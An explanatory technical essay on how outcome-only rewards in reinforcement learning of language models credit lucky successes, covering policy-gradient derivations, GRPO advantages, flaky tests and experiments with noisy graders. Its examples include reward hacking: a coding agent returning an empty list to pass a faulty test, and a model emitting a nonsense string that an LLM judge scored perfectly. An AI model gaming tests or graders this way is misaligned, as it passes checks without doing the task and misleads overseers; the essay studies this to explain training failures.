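# Lucky Successes in Reinforcement Learning: When Rewarding Them Averages Out and When It Distorts What Is Learned

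## Lucky successes and how outcome rewards credit them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task and receives a numerical reward based on how the attempt turned out, and training then makes the choices that led to high rewards more frequent. The reward often depends only on the result, so an agent can be rewarded for a careless answer that happens to be right or for a program that passes a test but does not work. A lucky success is a rewarded attempt whose reward did not come from doing the task in the intended way. Training reinforces these attempts just as it reinforces those that did the task as intended. Some of the resulting damage disappears over many attempts and some of it grows, but the two kinds can look identical when the reward is given.

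Philosophers of action have a well-known case with the same structure, which Donald Davidson (1973), in *Freedom to Act*, credits to Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone to kill him and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man wanted the death and his attempt caused it, yet Davidson doubted that he had killed his victim intentionally, since the causal chain "must follow the right sort of route". Bernstein, in *Deviant Causation and the Law*, tells the story with water buffalo and calls it a deviant causal chain, one in which the outcome comes about by means other than the planned ones. Theories of control are attempts to specify which routes are the right sort. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, argues that nothing in the physical events determines this. Keil compares deviant chains to the side effects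 of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wanted them.

Suppose the gunman is a learner in a simulation who takes the shot thousands of times and earns a reward of 1 for each death. If the pigs are there on only one attempt, training makes that wide shot slightly more frequent, but the next wide shots kill nobody and earn nothing, so the habit fades. If the pigs are there on every attempt, a wide shot always works. A novice who hits his target once in ten tries then does far better by frightening the pigs than by aiming, so training teaches him to stampede them reliably and not to shoot accurately. The first death involves the same movements and earns the same reward in both cases, which differ in whether later wide shots also kill the target.

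### From a reward to a change in behaviour

The agent chooses actions according to its policy, a set of probabilities that training adjusts. In a language model, each action is choosing the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy assigns a probability to every possible token. The model samples from these probabilities, so the same request can produce different attempts.

An outcome-only reward is one number for a whole attempt. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, explains that developers of language models use such rewards because whether code passes its tests depends on the finished code, and nobody has a good way to score each token. The training algorithm therefore converts the answer's score into an advantage and applies it to every token.

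The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, which is the reward expected beforehand. If an agent usually passes four times in ten, a pass has an advantage of 0.6 and a failure has one of −0.4. For each token the model drew, a policy-gradient algorithm computes the score, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would make that token more probable at that point. It multiplies each score by the advantage of the whole attempt, so that tokens from a better-than-expected attempt become more probable and tokens from a worse one become less so. It then adds up the results over all tokens and attempts and moves the parameters a short step in the direction of the total. That total is an estimate, from a limited sample, of the policy gradient, the direction that raises expected reward.

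This procedure does not examine how an attempt reached its result, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained about in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer. He called it "noise" when training then raises the probability of every token in those three, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the solution.

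Much current training of language models uses a particular way of computing the advantage, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the usual formula. The model makes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt gets

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards,

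with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Take ten attempts, of which four pass with reward 1 and six fail with reward 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so every pass gets an advantage of about +1.22 and every failure about −0.82. If all ten pass, or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

The rewards in such groups commonly come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or another model, here called the grader, checks each answer. The grader may compare a final answer with an answer key, or run a submitted program against unit tests, which are short programs that call the code and compare its output with the expected output. Graders make two kinds of mistakes. A false negative is a right result that the grader fails to reward. For example, Gupta and Joshi mention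 that a grader that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". A false positive is a wrong result that earns the reward, as when a test suite covers too few cases to expose a bug. The true reward is the reward that a faultless grader would give.

### Three methods and two questions

The running example is a coding agent, a language model that receives a bug report, edits the program's files, and gets a reward of 1 if the test suite then passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose its policy mixes three methods.

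With method A, the agent reads the code, looks for the cause of the bug and tries to repair it, which fixes the bug 60% of the time. With method B, the agent hastily patches the first suspicious line, which fixes the bug 30% of the time. With method C, the agent just makes the function return something like an empty list, which one badly written test accepts as correct. This never fixes the bug, but in the simplest version of the example the agent gets the reward on every attempt for as long as the faulty test stays in the suite. In the group of ten above, a pass by any of the three methods would have received the same +1.22.

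We can sort these successes by whether the same behaviour would earn the reward again for the same reason, and whether it earned the reward by doing the task.

| | It did the task | It did not do the task |
|---|---|---|
| **The reason for the reward will still be there next time** | Method A finds the cause of the bug and repairs it | Method C trips the faulty test |
| **The reason for the reward was a passing accident** | Method B's hasty patch happens to suit this particular bug | A wrong patch passes because a test that depends on timing happens to pass |

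The first question is why the method was rewarded, and the reason can be a good one even if the method sometimes fails. Method A fails on four tasks in ten, but it passes the others because of careful repair, which will help on the next task too. Davidson similarly distinguishes what a person could bring about "through blind luck", such as making a million dollars on the stock market, from what the person can do reliably.

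One-off luck is a chance influence on the reward that varies independently each time and does not depend on what the agent did. Benefiting from it once therefore makes the same behaviour no likelier to benefit again. The clearest example in the table is the wrong patch and the timing-dependent test. Method B is more mixed, because its 30% average is a stable property of hasty patches, and only the difference between one good result and that average is luck.

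Accidents that stay available are of two sorts. A repeatable quirk is a stable feature of the environment that rewards the same unintended behaviour each time, like a herd of pigs that never leaves. A broken check is a grader that accepts some recognisable class of wrong results. Karpathy described a broken check to Patel. He and his colleagues were training a model on mathematics problems, using a second language model to judge its solutions, when the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect level. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The model had found a string that was unlike anything in the judge's training data and that the judge gave full marks.

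The answer to the second question depends on how the designer defines the task. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer that rests on flawed steps is a false positive. Method B's working patches are true successes if the task is to make the bug go away, but lucky ones if the task is to understand the bug and then fix it.

### Where the luck comes from

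Some luck comes from the environment. *Quantile Credit Assignment*, a paper on training agents from their total reward, uses "luck" in roughly this sense and proposes a method for separating the effect of an agent's actions from random external factors. For the coding agent, these factors include how hard the next bug is and whether an online package index responds when the program needs it.

The agent's own random choices are another source of luck, but unlike the others, they are what training adjusts. A policy may propose the right repair only once in fifty attempts. Success on that attempt is lucky, but the repair will work again whenever the agent chooses it, and reinforcing it is how the policy improves. The misleading credit goes to actions in the same attempt that didn't contribute to the success. If the agent also renamed a variable for no reason, the renaming gets the same advantage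 as the repair. Because the renaming had no effect on the result, it is as likely to appear in failed attempts as in successful ones.

Luck in the grader is easiest to see in flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large software projects to flakiness. Developers who train coding agents try to remove such tests before training. The procedure in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) runs the known correct solution to each task three times in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and the tests in shuffled order, and keeps the task only if the outcomes are identical. In SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks, this removed 166 tasks, mostly because their tests depended on things like the order in which a program lists the members of a set, or an unstated time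 zone. A little randomness remains after filtering, and the procedure treats it as noise in the reward.

A filter of this kind detects tests that give inconsistent verdicts, but it cannot detect a test that is consistently wrong. The faulty test behind method C would give the correct solution the same verdict all three times, and the task would go into the training set. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines this distinction for graders in general. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, so the rates of false positives and false negatives stay constant throughout training. An error is systematic if it also depends on some other property of the response, called the trigger, such as a keyword or closeness to the right number. The error rates can then change during training because the model may learn to produce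 or avoid the trigger.

### The cancelling argument and the objection to it

The argument for not worrying about lucky successes is that the mistakes they cause cancel out. Suppose we compare one attempt by method A with one by method B, and the two results are independent. In 12% of such pairs B passes and A fails, so the update favours the worse method. In 42% A passes and B fails, so the update favours the better one. In the remaining 46% the results are equal. Updates favouring the better method outnumber the misleading ones by more than three to one, and over many attempts the net effect reflects the difference between the methods' average rewards. The needless renaming of a variable is likewise reinforced when it accompanies a success and discouraged when it accompanies a failure. A proof for policy gradients shows that luck that does not depend on the agent's action adds nothing to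 the expected update. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the broader claim that crediting whatever came before a reward leads to the best policy in the limit, but warns that this may take a long time when the earlier actions did not cause the reward.

The objection is that this works only for accidents that are independent of what the agent does. If method C replaces B, C passes every time and A fails on 40% of its attempts, so 40% of the pairs favour C and none favour A. No errors in the other direction cancel these, so longer training only strengthens the preference for doing nothing. That preference is even correct according to the rewards given, since C averages 1 and A averages 0.6. Gupta and Joshi draw a similar conclusion from the experimental literature, that the harm from a grading error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether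 the policy can find and reproduce it. They consider the evidence strong in a narrow range of settings and thin elsewhere, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a model from the Qwen family. The arithmetic for A and C is the same for any model, but not every model will necessarily find C.

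## Why one-off luck cancels in expectation

Counting pairs of attempts shows that updates favouring careful repair outnumber those favouring hasty patches, but the count covers only two methods and ignores the size of each update. A short proof covers any number of actions and any size of reward. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) proves the result for a family of training rules called REINFORCE. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 2000) gives a general form for agents whose actions also change the situations they meet later.

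Both results concern the expected update, which is the average over every attempt the policy might make and every chance outcome of those attempts, weighted by probability. A training run sees only a sample of these cases, so the proof shows the direction in which training moves on average, but not how far a particular run strays from it.

### The policy gradient and the score

Suppose first that the agent makes a single choice. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy gives to action a, and let q(a) be the average reward that action a earns. The expected reward is then

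J = the sum over all actions of π(a) × q(a).

Training adjusts the policy's parameters, written θ. Changing θ changes the probabilities but leaves q(a) alone, since a hasty patch works just as well or badly however often the agent tries one. Writing ∇ for the rate of change as θ changes, we get

∇J = the sum over all actions of ∇π(a) × q(a).

The agent cannot compute this sum directly, because it does not know q(a) and tries only one action at a time. It needs something that it can measure on a single attempt and that equals the sum on average. A rule of calculus provides it. The rate of change of log π(a) is ∇π(a) ÷ π(a), so ∇π(a) = π(a) × ∇log π(a), and therefore

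∇J = the sum over all actions of π(a) × ∇log π(a) × q(a).

Each term is now weighted by π(a), which is how often the policy chooses that action, so the sum is the average of ∇log π(a) × q(a) over actions that the policy draws. An agent can therefore estimate the gradient by multiplying the score, ∇log π(a), by the reward on each attempt and averaging the results. Sutton and colleagues point out that a policy oversamples the actions it already prefers, and the division by π(a) inside the score corrects for this. Without the correction, a popular action would be reinforced more just because it came up more often.

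The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever θ is, so making one action more likely makes others less likely, and the rates of change add up to 0. By the same rule of calculus, the score is zero when averaged over the policy's own choices. If every attempt earned the same reward regardless of what the agent did, the expected update would therefore be zero.

The expected update is therefore the covariance between the score and the reward, a measure of how far the two vary together. Williams similarly describes REINFORCE as a way of measuring the correlation between variations in behaviour and variations in reward. A chance influence on the reward that is uncorrelated with the agent's choice cannot contribute to the expected update.

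### Splitting the reward into an average and luck

To make this exact, write the reward of one attempt as

r = q(a) + e,

where e is the difference between this attempt's reward and the average for the action. Method B fixes the bug 30% of the time, so q(B) is 0.3. A patch that works earns 1, which makes e equal to +0.7, and a patch that fails earns 0, which makes e equal to −0.3. Three cases in ten at +0.7 and seven in ten at −0.3 average out to zero. For method A, with q(A) at 0.6, e is +0.4 in six cases out of ten and −0.6 in four, which also averages zero.

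The expected update now has two parts:

average of (score × r) = average of (score × q(a)) + average of (score × e).

For any fixed action, the score in the second part is a fixed number multiplied by a quantity that averages zero, so the product also averages zero. This holds for every action, so the second part averages zero overall. Only the first part remains, which is ∇J, the gradient of the expected reward.

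Some luck raises or lowers the reward of every action equally. Suppose today's bug is easy, which adds 0.1 to the success rate of every method. The chance part of the reward then averages 0.1 instead of zero for every action, but 0.1 times the average score is still zero. So the proof only requires the average luck to be the same for every action, not complete independence between luck and action. The spread of the luck can differ, as it does slightly between A and B.

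Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, make the stronger assumption that each reward carries noise from one fixed distribution, independent of what the agent has seen and done. They prove that REINFORCE then remains unbiased, and that the noise adds at most a variance term inversely proportional to the number of attempts. *ReDit* (2025), which deliberately adds random noise to a language model's rewards, contains the same calculation for that setting. The noise does not change the average gradient, and it increases the variance of a single attempt's update by the variance of the noise times the average squared score.

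The argument applies only to rewards that carry no information about the action. OpenAI's *Proof for Don't Let the Past Distract You* gives the example of someone who chooses each morning, with equal chances, between jogging and going to work early. Nothing that happened before the choice changes those odds, but once we know that the person went to work early, we know that there was no jog. Similarly, rewards that came before an action carry no information about it and drop out of the expected update, whereas a reward that depends on the action does carry information. When the coding agent uses A and B equally often, a pass is twice as likely to have come from A as from B. The score therefore no longer averages zero among passes, and the agent learns from that imbalance.

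### From one choice to a whole attempt

Taking the logarithm lets us extend this result to the thousands of choices in a language model's attempt. The probability of a whole attempt is a product of many factors, some from the policy (the probability of each token) and some from the environment (such as the chance that a test times out), so its logarithm is a sum. Liu explains in the course notes *Policy Gradients* that the environment's terms do not contain θ, so they vanish when we take the rate of change with respect to θ. This leaves the sum of the token scores, which training multiplies by the reward. The estimate is therefore right on average even if we don't know how likely a test is to time out.

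Changing the policy also changes how often the agent encounters each situation. Sutton and colleagues prove that the gradient contains no term for this change, so no further correction is needed as long as the agent gathers its experience by following the policy.

Williams proved the result for episodes with a single reward at the end. In simulations, he found that the algorithm learned especially slowly in this setting, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything the agent did. The credit and blame for incidental choices, such as needlessly renaming a variable, cancel on average but make each estimate noisier.

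### Careful repair against hasty patches

The smallest useful policy has one parameter, a logit θ, which sets the probability of choosing method A to p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. At θ = 0, the agent is equally likely to choose A or B. Williams gives the score for this kind of policy as 1 − p when the agent chooses A and −p when it chooses B, so at θ = 0 the scores are +0.5 and −0.5. A positive update to θ makes A more likely, and a negative one makes B more likely.

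The expected reward is 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p), and its gradient is p(1 − p) × (0.6 − 0.3), which is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 at p = 0.5. The four possible outcomes of one attempt are as follows, before we multiply by the size of the training step.

| Attempt | How often | Update without a baseline | Update with a baseline of 0.45 | Part of the latter due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 30% | +0.5 | +0.275 | +0.20 |
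| A fails | 20% | 0 | −0.225 | −0.30 |
| B passes | 15% | −0.5 | −0.275 | −0.35 |
| B fails | 35% | 0 | +0.225 | +0.15 |

Without a baseline, 30% of updates push towards A, 15% push towards B, and 55% are zero because a failure earns nothing. The average update is 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, which matches the formula. Single updates have a standard deviation of about 0.33, more than four times the average. The standard deviation of an average over n attempts, called the standard error, is 0.33 ÷ √n. After about 76 attempts, it falls to half of 0.075, which puts the expected average two standard errors from zero. With that many attempts, luck makes the estimated gradient point towards B only about 2% of the time.

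The policy currently earns 0.45 on average. Subtracting this baseline from each reward leaves the mean update at 0.075, because the score has mean zero and a constant times the score therefore averages zero. Every attempt now moves the policy, including failures, with about 65% of updates pushing towards A and 35% towards B. Misleading updates are more common than before, but the estimate is more reliable because the updates are smaller and failures now provide information. The standard deviation falls to about 0.24, so about 40 attempts are enough.

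A badly chosen constant increases the variance instead. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) proves that adding a constant to the advantage leaves the average gradient unchanged but adds variance that grows with the square of the constant. In the example, a reward of 2 for a pass and 1 for a failure, with no baseline, does not change which method is better or by how much. But it raises the number of attempts required from 76 to about 414, because the agent now reinforces whatever it does and has to detect the difference between two large updates.

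The average reward is the best constant baseline here. Liu notes that this holds only when every action's score has the same size, and that in general the best constant gives more weight to the rewards of actions with large scores. If the agent chose A 90% of the time, its average reward would be 0.57 but the best baseline would be 0.33, close to B's average, because B's score would be nine times as large as A's. The refinement may help little in practice, as Williams cites simulations by Peter Dayan in which such a baseline sped up learning only slightly.

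The last column of the table shows what the baseline removed and what remains. Method A's average is 0.15 above the baseline and its score is +0.5; method B's average is 0.15 below and its score is −0.5. The part of the update that reflects the real difference between the methods is the product of these two numbers, so it is +0.075 on every attempt. All the remaining scatter comes from luck in the outcomes. No constant baseline can reduce this scatter further. A further reduction requires an estimate of the luck in each attempt, which hindsight baselines try to provide.

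### What "cancel" means

Suppose the first attempt in a run is a hasty patch (method B) that works. Its update is −0.275, the sum of +0.075 for the real difference and −0.35 for luck. With a step size of 0.1, θ falls by 0.0275 and the probability of choosing A drops from 50% to 49.3%. Nothing afterwards reverses this particular change, but method B's other attempts offset it on average. For every three hasty patches that work, each with a luck term of −0.35, an average of seven fail, each with a luck term of +0.15, so the totals of −1.05 and +1.05 cancel. In any actual ten hasty patches, five may work or only one, and then the luck terms do not cancel.

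Accumulated luck grows with the number of attempts, but more slowly than the contribution from the real difference. Over 40 attempts at even odds, the real difference contributes 40 × 0.075 = 3.0 to the total update, and luck typically adds or subtracts about 1.5. Over 4,000 attempts, if the policy stayed at even odds throughout, the figures would be 300 and 15. The typical effect of luck would therefore fall from a half to a twentieth of the real difference's contribution.

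The expected update still depends on the difference in average reward between the methods, so method B gets credit for its 30% success rate. If the only alternative never worked, the expected update would be 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 towards hasty patching, and the agent would learn to patch hastily.

### The conditions

*Luck must not depend on the action.* Any reward can be split into an average for the action, q(a), and a remainder, e, that averages zero. The proof therefore always applies, but it cancels only the accidents that fall in the remainder. If a test depends on timing and slow programs happen to pass it more often, an agent whose patches slow the program down earns more on average. That accident is then part of q(a) and does not cancel. Timor and colleagues prove that an error in the reward that depends on the action adds its own gradient to the true one, and that averaging over more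 attempts does not remove it. This condition rules out repeatable quirks and broken checks. For method C, which trips the faulty test every time, q(C) is 1 and e is always zero, so there is no luck to cancel.

*The attempts must come from the current policy.* The score averages zero only over the current policy's own choices. Suppose the policy now chooses A 60% of the time, but the attempts date from when it chose A half the time. The scores are +0.4 for A and −0.6 for B, which average −0.1 over the old attempts. If every attempt received a reward of 1 by luck, training on them would push the agent towards B, even though A was rewarded equally. Developers who reuse old attempts correct for this by weighting each one by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, here 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, which brings the average score back to zero. Liu calls this a local correction because the weights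 grow noisier as the two policies diverge and the agent also begins to meet different situations.

*The estimator must be unbiased.* Williams's proof requires a baseline that does not depend on the action just taken. GRPO's group mean breaks this rule because it includes the attempt's own reward. In a group of ten, before the division by the standard deviation, this shrinks the expected update by a tenth without changing its direction. Other departures from an unbiased estimator do more than rescale the update. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse training in which a coin flip decides every reward, so every success is luck. They prove that GRPO's advantage then averages zero, but that clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability, still makes the model's outputs less varied.

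*The steps must be small.* The gradient describes the effect of a slight change in θ. With a step size of 20 instead of 0.1, the single lucky patch above would cut the probability of choosing A from 50% to 0.4%, and the attempts that should have offset it would come from a policy that almost never chooses A. Small steps prevent a few early accidents from shifting the policy this far. Sutton and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy when the step sizes shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit. However, their proof uses the exact expected update at each step, so it involves no sampling luck.

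*The agent must keep trying the alternatives.* Other draws can cancel a lucky one only if the agent makes them. An agent that uses A half the time, with its average reward as the baseline, needs about 40 attempts to put the expected update two standard errors from zero. It needs about 145 if it uses A one time in ten, and about 1,460 if it uses A one time in a hundred. So an unlucky run that makes A rare also slows the correction, which can lead to lock-in, where the agent settles on the worse method for good. Williams reports that a simple relative of the rule used here always has some chance of lock-in, even though its expected update always points towards the better action. Williams compares this to a random walk that is biased towards one of two exits but sometimes leaves by the other.

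## Random grading errors and how much they slow learning

The proof that luck cancels out requires luck to be the same on average for every action, and a grader's mistakes do not quite meet this condition. Careful repair produces more right results than hasty patching, so it loses more reward to false negatives, which affect only right results, and gains less from false positives, which affect only wrong ones. Part of the error therefore changes each method's average reward and does not cancel. If the errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the result is right, this part shrinks the difference between the methods' average rewards but does not change their order unless the grader is worse than a coin toss.

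### The reward that the grader pays

Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one. Let f be the false-positive rate among wrong results and n the false-negative rate among right ones. A wrong result then earns f on average and a right one earns 1 − n. One formula covers both:

expected paid reward = f + J × r*, where J = 1 − f − n.

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the grader's acceptance rate for right results minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. A perfect grader has a J of 1, a grader that decides by coin toss has a J of 0, and a grader that accepts wrong results more often than right ones has a negative J.

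Suppose the coding agent's grader has f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, so that J = 0.7. Method A (careful repair) then earns 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52 on average, and method B (the hasty patch) earns 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.31. The gap has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.21, but A still earns more. The added 0.1 does not affect the expected update, because adding a constant to every reward leaves that update unchanged.

When the agent is equally likely to choose A or B, grading errors reduce the average update from 0.075 to 0.0525. Individual updates vary almost as much as before, so the agent needs more attempts to tell the methods apart. If it uses its average reward as the baseline, it needs about 84 attempts instead of 40 for the expected update to be two standard errors from zero. The number of attempts needed is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ J², so it rises to about 1,100 when f and n are both 0.4 (J = 0.2).

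In GRPO, the same error rates slow learning more on hard problems, because GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that random errors multiply the expected gradient by exactly J if the advantage is simply the reward minus its mean. GRPO's division also multiplies the gradient by the standard deviation of the true rewards divided by that of the rewards given. For a bug that the agent fixes 45% of the time, the two standard deviations are almost equal, and the update keeps 71% of its size. For a bug that it fixes 5% of the time, most of the rewards given are false positives, and the update keeps only 45%.

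### Learning, drift and reversal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such a grader does over a long training run. They sort a model's possible answers to a problem into recurring ways of solving it, and treat these as competing types in a population. Types that earn more than the average become more common and the others become rarer, much as in natural selection. Let p be the probability that an attempt is wrong. In its simplest form, for GRPO with small steps and large groups, their equation is

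rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × [p(1 − p)]²,

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the paid rewards.

Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side. When J is positive, wrong attempts die out, and when it is negative, they take over. When J is zero, the policy drifts randomly with its samples, with no systematic change. As long as J is positive, more noise slows learning but doesn't change the end point. At J = 0.5, Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps. The equation also implies that a model that never solves a problem cannot learn to, whatever the grader, because it has no right attempts to reinforce.

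To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. For each attempt, they chose at random whether to flip the unit tests' verdict. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first try. After training, the averages were as follows.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Held-out problems solved |
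|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The results support the prediction about direction. They are weaker evidence that noise changes only the speed of learning, since the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues do not determine their final accuracy. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly complete, given how little the model gained at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model gets worse, it may write answers that exceed the length limit. The training software gives these answers a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

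The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false positives do more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say that their results on late training support this, but those results suggest the opposite. According to the theory, the share of wrong attempts after t steps eventually falls as 1 ÷ t² when there are no false negatives, but only as 1 ÷ t when there are some. False positives alone should therefore do less damage in the long run.

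The factor J ÷ σ is a better explanation. At the start of training, about 87% of attempts are wrong. A grader that makes only false negatives rewards few attempts, but all of them are right. A grader that makes only false positives rewards 74% of attempts, and about five in six of those are wrong. Rare rewards have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it enlarges them. As a result, J ÷ σ is 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. In groups of eight attempts, the size used in these runs, the figures are closer, about 0.75 and 0.60. The order should reverse once most attempts are right, so the finding may apply only to problems the model usually fails.

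### Why the measured cost varies so much

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the greatest tolerance of grading errors. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and flipped every reward for a random share of the questions, so that right answers to those questions earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. With 40% of the questions flipped, which gives J = 0.2, the model's best score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed.

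Another experiment by Lv and colleagues helps explain why this run lost less than four points, even though a grader with J = 0.2 should slow learning severely. They rewarded the same model for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers, and its score peaked at 70.21%. They conclude that the model had mostly learned to reason before this training, which only brought the ability out. If so, most of the climb from 5% did not need correct grading, which added less than six points on this test. Flipping the grades for 40% of the questions removed 3.8 of those points, about two thirds. The comparison is rough because all the scores are peaks, and the model trained on phrases later got worse as its answers became too long to finish.

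Noise hurt other models more. Qwen-2.5-3B also learned with grades flipped on 40% of questions, but more slowly than the larger model. Llama-3.1-8B, which was much weaker than the Qwen models even without noise, fell to 0% on MATH-500 with grades flipped on only 30% of questions. J was still 0.4 at that noise level, so the population model predicts slow improvement, not collapse.

El Mansouri and colleagues randomly flipped the rewards of individual responses and found large drops in accuracy in models that had done well with clean rewards. They measured accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) or competition mathematics (MATH). The scores below come from a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

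| Model and test | No errors | f = 0.1, n = 0.2 (J = 0.7) | f = 0.3, n = 0.4 (J = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

Losses in these experiments ranged from 0.2 points, for Llama-3.2-3B at J = 0.3, to 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at f = 0.4 and n = 0.5. Neither model size nor family explains the pattern. Qwen3-4B lost more than half its score in conditions that barely affected a Llama model of similar size, which is the opposite of what Lv and colleagues found for the two families. Llama-3.2-3B scored higher with more noise, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

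El Mansouri and colleagues penalised the policy for moving away from the starting model. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Training settles where the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty. Random grading errors weaken the reward's effect by the factor J but leave the penalty's unchanged, so the policy settles closer to the starting model.

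In the running example, suppose the agent starts at even odds and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. The reward and the penalty then balance at θ = gap ÷ 0.1, where the gap is the difference between the average paid rewards of A and B. With a perfect grader, θ is 3 and the agent ends up choosing A 95% of the time. With J = 0.7, θ is 2.1 and the agent ends up choosing A only 89% of the time. Longer training does not remove this difference, though reducing the weight to 0.07 would. El Mansouri and colleagues prove for GRPO that noise lowers the final accuracy in this way, and the equations in *Rate or Fate?* also give an intermediate end point once they include a penalty. The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning therefore applies to training without a KL penalty, which both Rad and colleagues and Lv and colleagues used.

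El Mansouri and colleagues also left out clipping, the usual limit on the size of each update. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short experiment raised the noisy score by about 6 points, so some of the loss may come from unstable updates. But clipping does not restore the part of the signal that the errors remove. Rad and colleagues calculate that with small steps, clipping has almost no effect on the average direction of learning.

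If two training runs stop at the same point, the one that learns more slowly looks like the worse one. Both Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues compared their runs after a fixed number of passes through the data. Lv and colleagues show 150 steps and say performance had levelled off by then, so stopping early is less likely to explain their remaining gap.

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected that flipping single responses would only slow convergence. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Plesner and colleagues that found single flips more harmful. The best reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run when up to 15% of whole groups were flipped, but fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points when 10% of individual samples were flipped. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain the difference. If all ten attempts at a problem are wrong, flipping the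 whole group gives each of them a reward of 1, so every advantage is still zero. If each attempt has its own 10% chance of a flip, at least one wrong attempt earns a reward in 65% of such groups. When only one does, its advantage is +3. These accidental rewards average out, but they add noise from problems that would otherwise have had no effect.

The experiments differ in several of these respects at once, so they do not show how much each one matters. The differences between models are the hardest to explain, because J describes only the grader.

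### Errors that return with the question

Rad et al. and El Mansouri et al. generated each grading error independently, so a wrong answer that had been rewarded once was no more likely to be rewarded again than any other wrong answer. Lv et al. tied errors to particular questions, but the 150 training steps they show, at 128 questions each, cover only 19,200 of their 57,000 questions. Few questions can have come up twice, so the model had little chance to learn from a repeated error.

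Unlike a random grading error, a mistake in an answer key repeats. If the key lists 7 and the right answer is 12, the grader rejects 12 and rewards 7 every time the question comes up. Most training runs pass through their data several times, and most graders are programs that give the same answer the same grade each time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, criticise random flips as a model of real errors for this reason.

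The formula for J still works if we apply it to one question at a time. When the key is wrong, the grader rejects every right answer, so n = 1 and J = −f, where f is the share of the model's wrong answers that match the key. If the model never gives the answer in the key, J is zero and every attempt earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. If the model often gives that answer, J is negative and training reinforces the mistake. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling wrong labels "inactive" if the model cannot produce them and "active" if it can.

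Training can still improve the model overall when a few answer keys are wrong. Suppose 30% of the keys are wrong and half of the model's wrong answers to those questions match them. The average J is then 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. Because this is positive, training reinforces a habit that helps on all questions. But if a question with a wrong key appears often enough, the model can also learn the wrong answer to it.

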